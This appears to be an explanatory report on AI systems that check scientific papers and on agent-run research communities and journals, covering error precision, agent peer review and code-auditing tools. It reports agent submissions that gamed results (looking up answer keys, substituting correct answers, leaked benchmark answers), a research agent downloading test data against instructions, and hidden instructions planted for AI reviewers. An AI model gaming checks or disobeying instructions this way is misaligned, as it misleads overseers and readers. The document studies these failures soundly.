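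Unequal boosts break exact conservation unless something else in the method compensates. For example, two opposite pushes of 10 units cancel, but if the method doubles one and triples the other, they become 20 and 30, leaving 10 units over. To call this a major error, a checker would also have to show that nothing compensates, that the paper claims exact conservation for the boosted pushes, and that the leftover is large enough to affect the paper's results. The checker can't determine the last of these from the equations, because it depends on the simulations.

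### What a few checked entries can show

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own. Torrey's assessments support the objection to individual entries, but they can't show how many others are wrong, because he looked at only a few and chose papers he already knew. Even if someone drew five entries at random and found all five mistaken, the true share could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

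In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reports using AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five mistakes were real. One was in his own 2023 paper, where GPT-5.6 Sol found a fault in the proof of a theorem, in a section he had long had doubts about. This result is encouraging, but with only five flags, up to 45% of such flags could still be false. Mathematics also suits this kind of checking because a reader who knows the subject can follow a flagged step and decide whether it holds.

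Tests of AI checkers often measure recall, the share of real errors that a checker finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that recall on errors in policy research rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The dispute over the astrophysics audit is about precision, the share of flagged errors that are real. A checker can have high recall and low precision. Suppose 659 papers make 50 claims each, and 300 of these 32,950 claims are wrong. A checker with 99% recall finds 297 of them. If it also flags 2% of the sound claims, it adds 653 false alarms, which make up more than two thirds of everything it flags.

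Specialists could estimate the audit's precision by judging 100 of its 872 entries, drawn at random. The result would probably be within ten percentage points of the true figure.

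## AI agents that review one another's papers

Specialists have time to check only a small share of the papers that agents can write, so some projects have agents review them too. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes the first conference where agents were both the main authors and the reviewers, with humans as co-authors and additional reviewers.

A much larger experiment followed in 2026, when 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks doing research and reviewing one another's work. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv, describes the experiment, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account. People chose the topics and supplied hardware and money, but weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies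 on subjects including machine learning, solar physics and checks of medical research, according to *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026).

Each study came with its code and data, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. A reviewer could therefore read only the paper, read the code as well, or run the code. These three methods caught different mistakes.

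### Corrections before publication

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Maier doesn't report how many claims needed correcting, so the share that were corrected is unknown. Still, these agents were more willing to revisit a result than the ones in *Into the Unknown*, which mostly accepted their own lenient checks.

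Agents also recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and got the same result for every claim they tested. This shows that the papers reported those outputs accurately, but the experiments could still be unsound, because a flaw in an experiment would also affect its saved outputs.

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor. When the referees stopped because their credit for model calls had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a gap between code and claim in each:

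- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor found the faults by reading. Running these programs again would probably have reproduced the reported results, since the faults were in the programs.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. This self-review changed the result, not just the wording, but it began with an outside warning about what to look for.

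### What referees learn from the text alone

The journal's ordinary referees read only the text. They wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An objection was therefore almost no evidence of a flaw. If half of all drafts were broken, an objection would raise the probability that a draft was broken from 50% to only about 52%.

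According to Maier, the referees repeated their objections because the revised papers disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The referees were right that a weakness was still there if the revision only disclosed it. But they treated honest and misleading papers almost alike, which gives authors little reason to be honest.

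Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers through their papers. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) points to cases of researchers hiding instructions to AI reviewers in published figures.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence on rigour came from two Gemini models that read only the text, comparing 202 agent studies with matched human preprints without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 2.08 higher for how well their claims matched the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty.

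The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges may also be unreliable, because all 21 text-only judge configurations the researchers tested failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. Maier doesn't say whether the two Gemini judges were among them.

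The evidence on novelty is stronger. The researchers compared 125 agent studies of continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. Only 20% of the agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of the human papers. Fixes that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 11% of the agent studies and 76% of the human papers. The comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences select papers partly for novelty, but selection would have to be very strong to explain gaps this large.

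### Running the criticisms

A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from the referees into scripts and ran them on the data deposited with the papers.

| Criticism | Number tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the major criticisms mattered to the conclusion, but the editor had to test them to find out which. Major criticisms succeeded more than twice as often as minor ones, so the referees' labels were informative. Still, an editor who tested only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion.

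Maier doesn't define "overturned". It could mean that an effect reversed, disappeared, or only lost statistical significance, which can easily happen to a real effect when a script removes some of the data. The counts are also of criticisms, not papers. Several successful criticisms may have concerned the same paper, so the counts don't show that half of the papers were wrong.

A script can also run without errors and still test a bad criticism, for example by leaving out data that belong in the analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a paper on using agents to reanalyse data in different ways, proposes a procedure that allows for this. An editor would first check that the main estimates reproduce, then give the referees a few analytical choices that change the conclusion. The authors could then explain why an alternative doesn't suit their study, or accept that their conclusion depends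 on the choice they made. People would still decide which analysis was appropriate, partly because the agents make mistakes in their own code.

### Mistakes that survive a rerun

Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. If a method really raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, an experiment with 50 questions for each method would find a significant difference less than a fifth of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would take about 350 questions for each method. The withdrawn paper's 64.6% is similarly inconclusive about whether the method works.

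Rerunning such an experiment on the same data gives the same non-significant result, so it can't expose a mistake in the sentence that interprets that result. A referee can find the mistake by reading. The journal's referees flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of submissions, although some of those flags may be false alarms if the referees were as indiscriminate here as they were with the corrected drafts.

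This mistake matters more in a community that publishes many negative results. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Once the agents got equal credit for negative results, they cited those results as often as positive ones. That removes a reason to exaggerate success, but it also lets an unsupported claim of "no effect" spread as easily as an unsupported discovery.

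Agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, they plotted a "collapse" of self-improvement that was really thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a service too many requests. Repeating the run under the same limit could have produced the same collapse, but reading the error messages would have revealed the cause.

### Referees from the same model family

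About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model family shared blind spots. If an editor picked three referees at random from these agents, all three would run on Claude about 30% of the time, and they would then all miss any flaw in their shared blind spots.

Some organisers use reviewers built on different models. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science were based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). Torres describes MoltJournal, where agents earn the right to publish by reviewing, and panels come from different model families when possible. A mixed panel can catch mistakes that only one family tends to miss, but different families also make many of the same errors. Reviewers who read only the paper also can't see a leak in the code, whichever models they are built on.

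Giving agents separate roles has similar limits. Torres also summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team used coordinator, executor and reviewer agents in a protein-design competition. The reviewer helped, but the agents shared assumptions, so its review didn't guarantee correct work.

### Checking a report against its code

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, a system that checks reports by reading and running their code. It lists a report's claims, links each one to the code that should implement it, and looks for mismatches. It then runs the experiments and compares the results with the reported numbers. It can repair a file path or a software setting but can't change the method.

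The researchers tested it on work by AutoSOTA, an automated research system that has released 188 repositories of reports and code. They left out 92, mostly because data or trained models were missing. To establish the right answers for the other 96, they had three Claude models suggest faults, which three of the researchers then checked. They also inspected repositories where the models had found nothing. They found mismatches between report and code in 28 repositories. The most common were methods that differed substantially from their description (10) and leaks of data or answers (7).

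The table compares ReAgent with Codex and with Static-Audit, an adaptation of an earlier checker. All three ran on GPT-5.4. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| System | Faulty repositories flagged (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) | Flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 30 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59 |

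Static-Audit flagged almost everything. Codex could read and run the code, but it flagged 68% of the faulty repositories and 69% of the sound ones, which is no better than chance, so access to the code is not enough to tell them apart. ReAgent flagged 82% of the faulty repositories and 24% of the sound ones. But ReAgent's developers also decided what counted as a fault, and the other systems use different categories, so some of the other systems' false alarms may be real problems of another kind.

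Running the code was a poor way to find mismatches between the code and the report. Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those 33 (24%) had mismatches, a rate not much lower than the 32% among repositories that didn't reproduce their numbers. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code. In one repository, the report credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the evaluation code used a different one.

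Reviewers still need to run the code, because reading alone can't show whether it produces the reported numbers. But a failed rerun doesn't prove that a report is false. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got only 30.66. ReAgent couldn't run the full procedure because the file that should have held a trained model was a web page, so it correctly recorded the attempt as blocked instead of calling the claim false.

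### Checking a report against the whole record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker much more to read. Its research agent saves each step of a project in order, including the questions, results and versions of the code. Separate audit agents then search this record. The standard kind can only read it, while another kind can also run new analyses.

To test the read-only kind, the researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. They did this five times with different selections of claims. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms:

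F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of false claims caught, *FP* the number of sound claims wrongly flagged, and *FN* the number of false claims missed. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the average score was 0.965. This implies fewer than two mistakes per 50 claims, so the auditor wrongly flagged at most about 7% of the sound ones. When the auditor had only the report, the score fell to 0.268, which implies that the auditor caught no more than about eight of the 25 false claims. The auditor ran no experiments in either condition, so the whole improvement came from the additional material it could read.

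ReAgent scored lower at finding mismatches (0.687), but its task was harder. Queen and colleagues changed the report after the research had finished, so the record still contained the true version. ReAgent had to find faults that an agent had made during the research, and in those cases the code itself may be wrong.

How well auditors do also depends on how a system organises its records. They did worse with the records of two other research systems. In one test, a report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The relevant summary left out the true figure and only pointed to the file that contained it.

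The researchers also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight participants had an hour to review a paper with 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and code but could not use AI. The other four also had the research record and an audit agent.

| Measure | Paper and code only | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
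| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but there were only four people in each group. It's also unclear how much of it came from the record and how much from having any AI help, since an ordinary coding agent might have helped the first group too. Even with an audit agent, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors on average. The 19 findings that matched no planted error may be real errors, because an agent had written the paper and may have made mistakes of its own. In one session, a participant used a figure in the paper to dispute an error that the audit agent had reported, and the agent withdrew it.

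Audit agents also found errors that nobody had planted. In a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the research agent had downloaded the test data despite an instruction not to. An audit agent traced this to a particular round of work, so the researchers could restore an earlier version and continue with tighter restrictions. In a genetics project, an audit agent found that the research agent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which undermined that round's conclusion.

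The same project had reported that a certain class of genes was rich in promising drug targets. Audit agents that could run code repeated the analysis, adjusting for how thoroughly scientists had documented each gene. The link weakened, and only the part concerning small-molecule drugs held up. The original analysis had not considered whether differences in documentation could explain the link, so checking the report against the record alone would not have tested that possibility.
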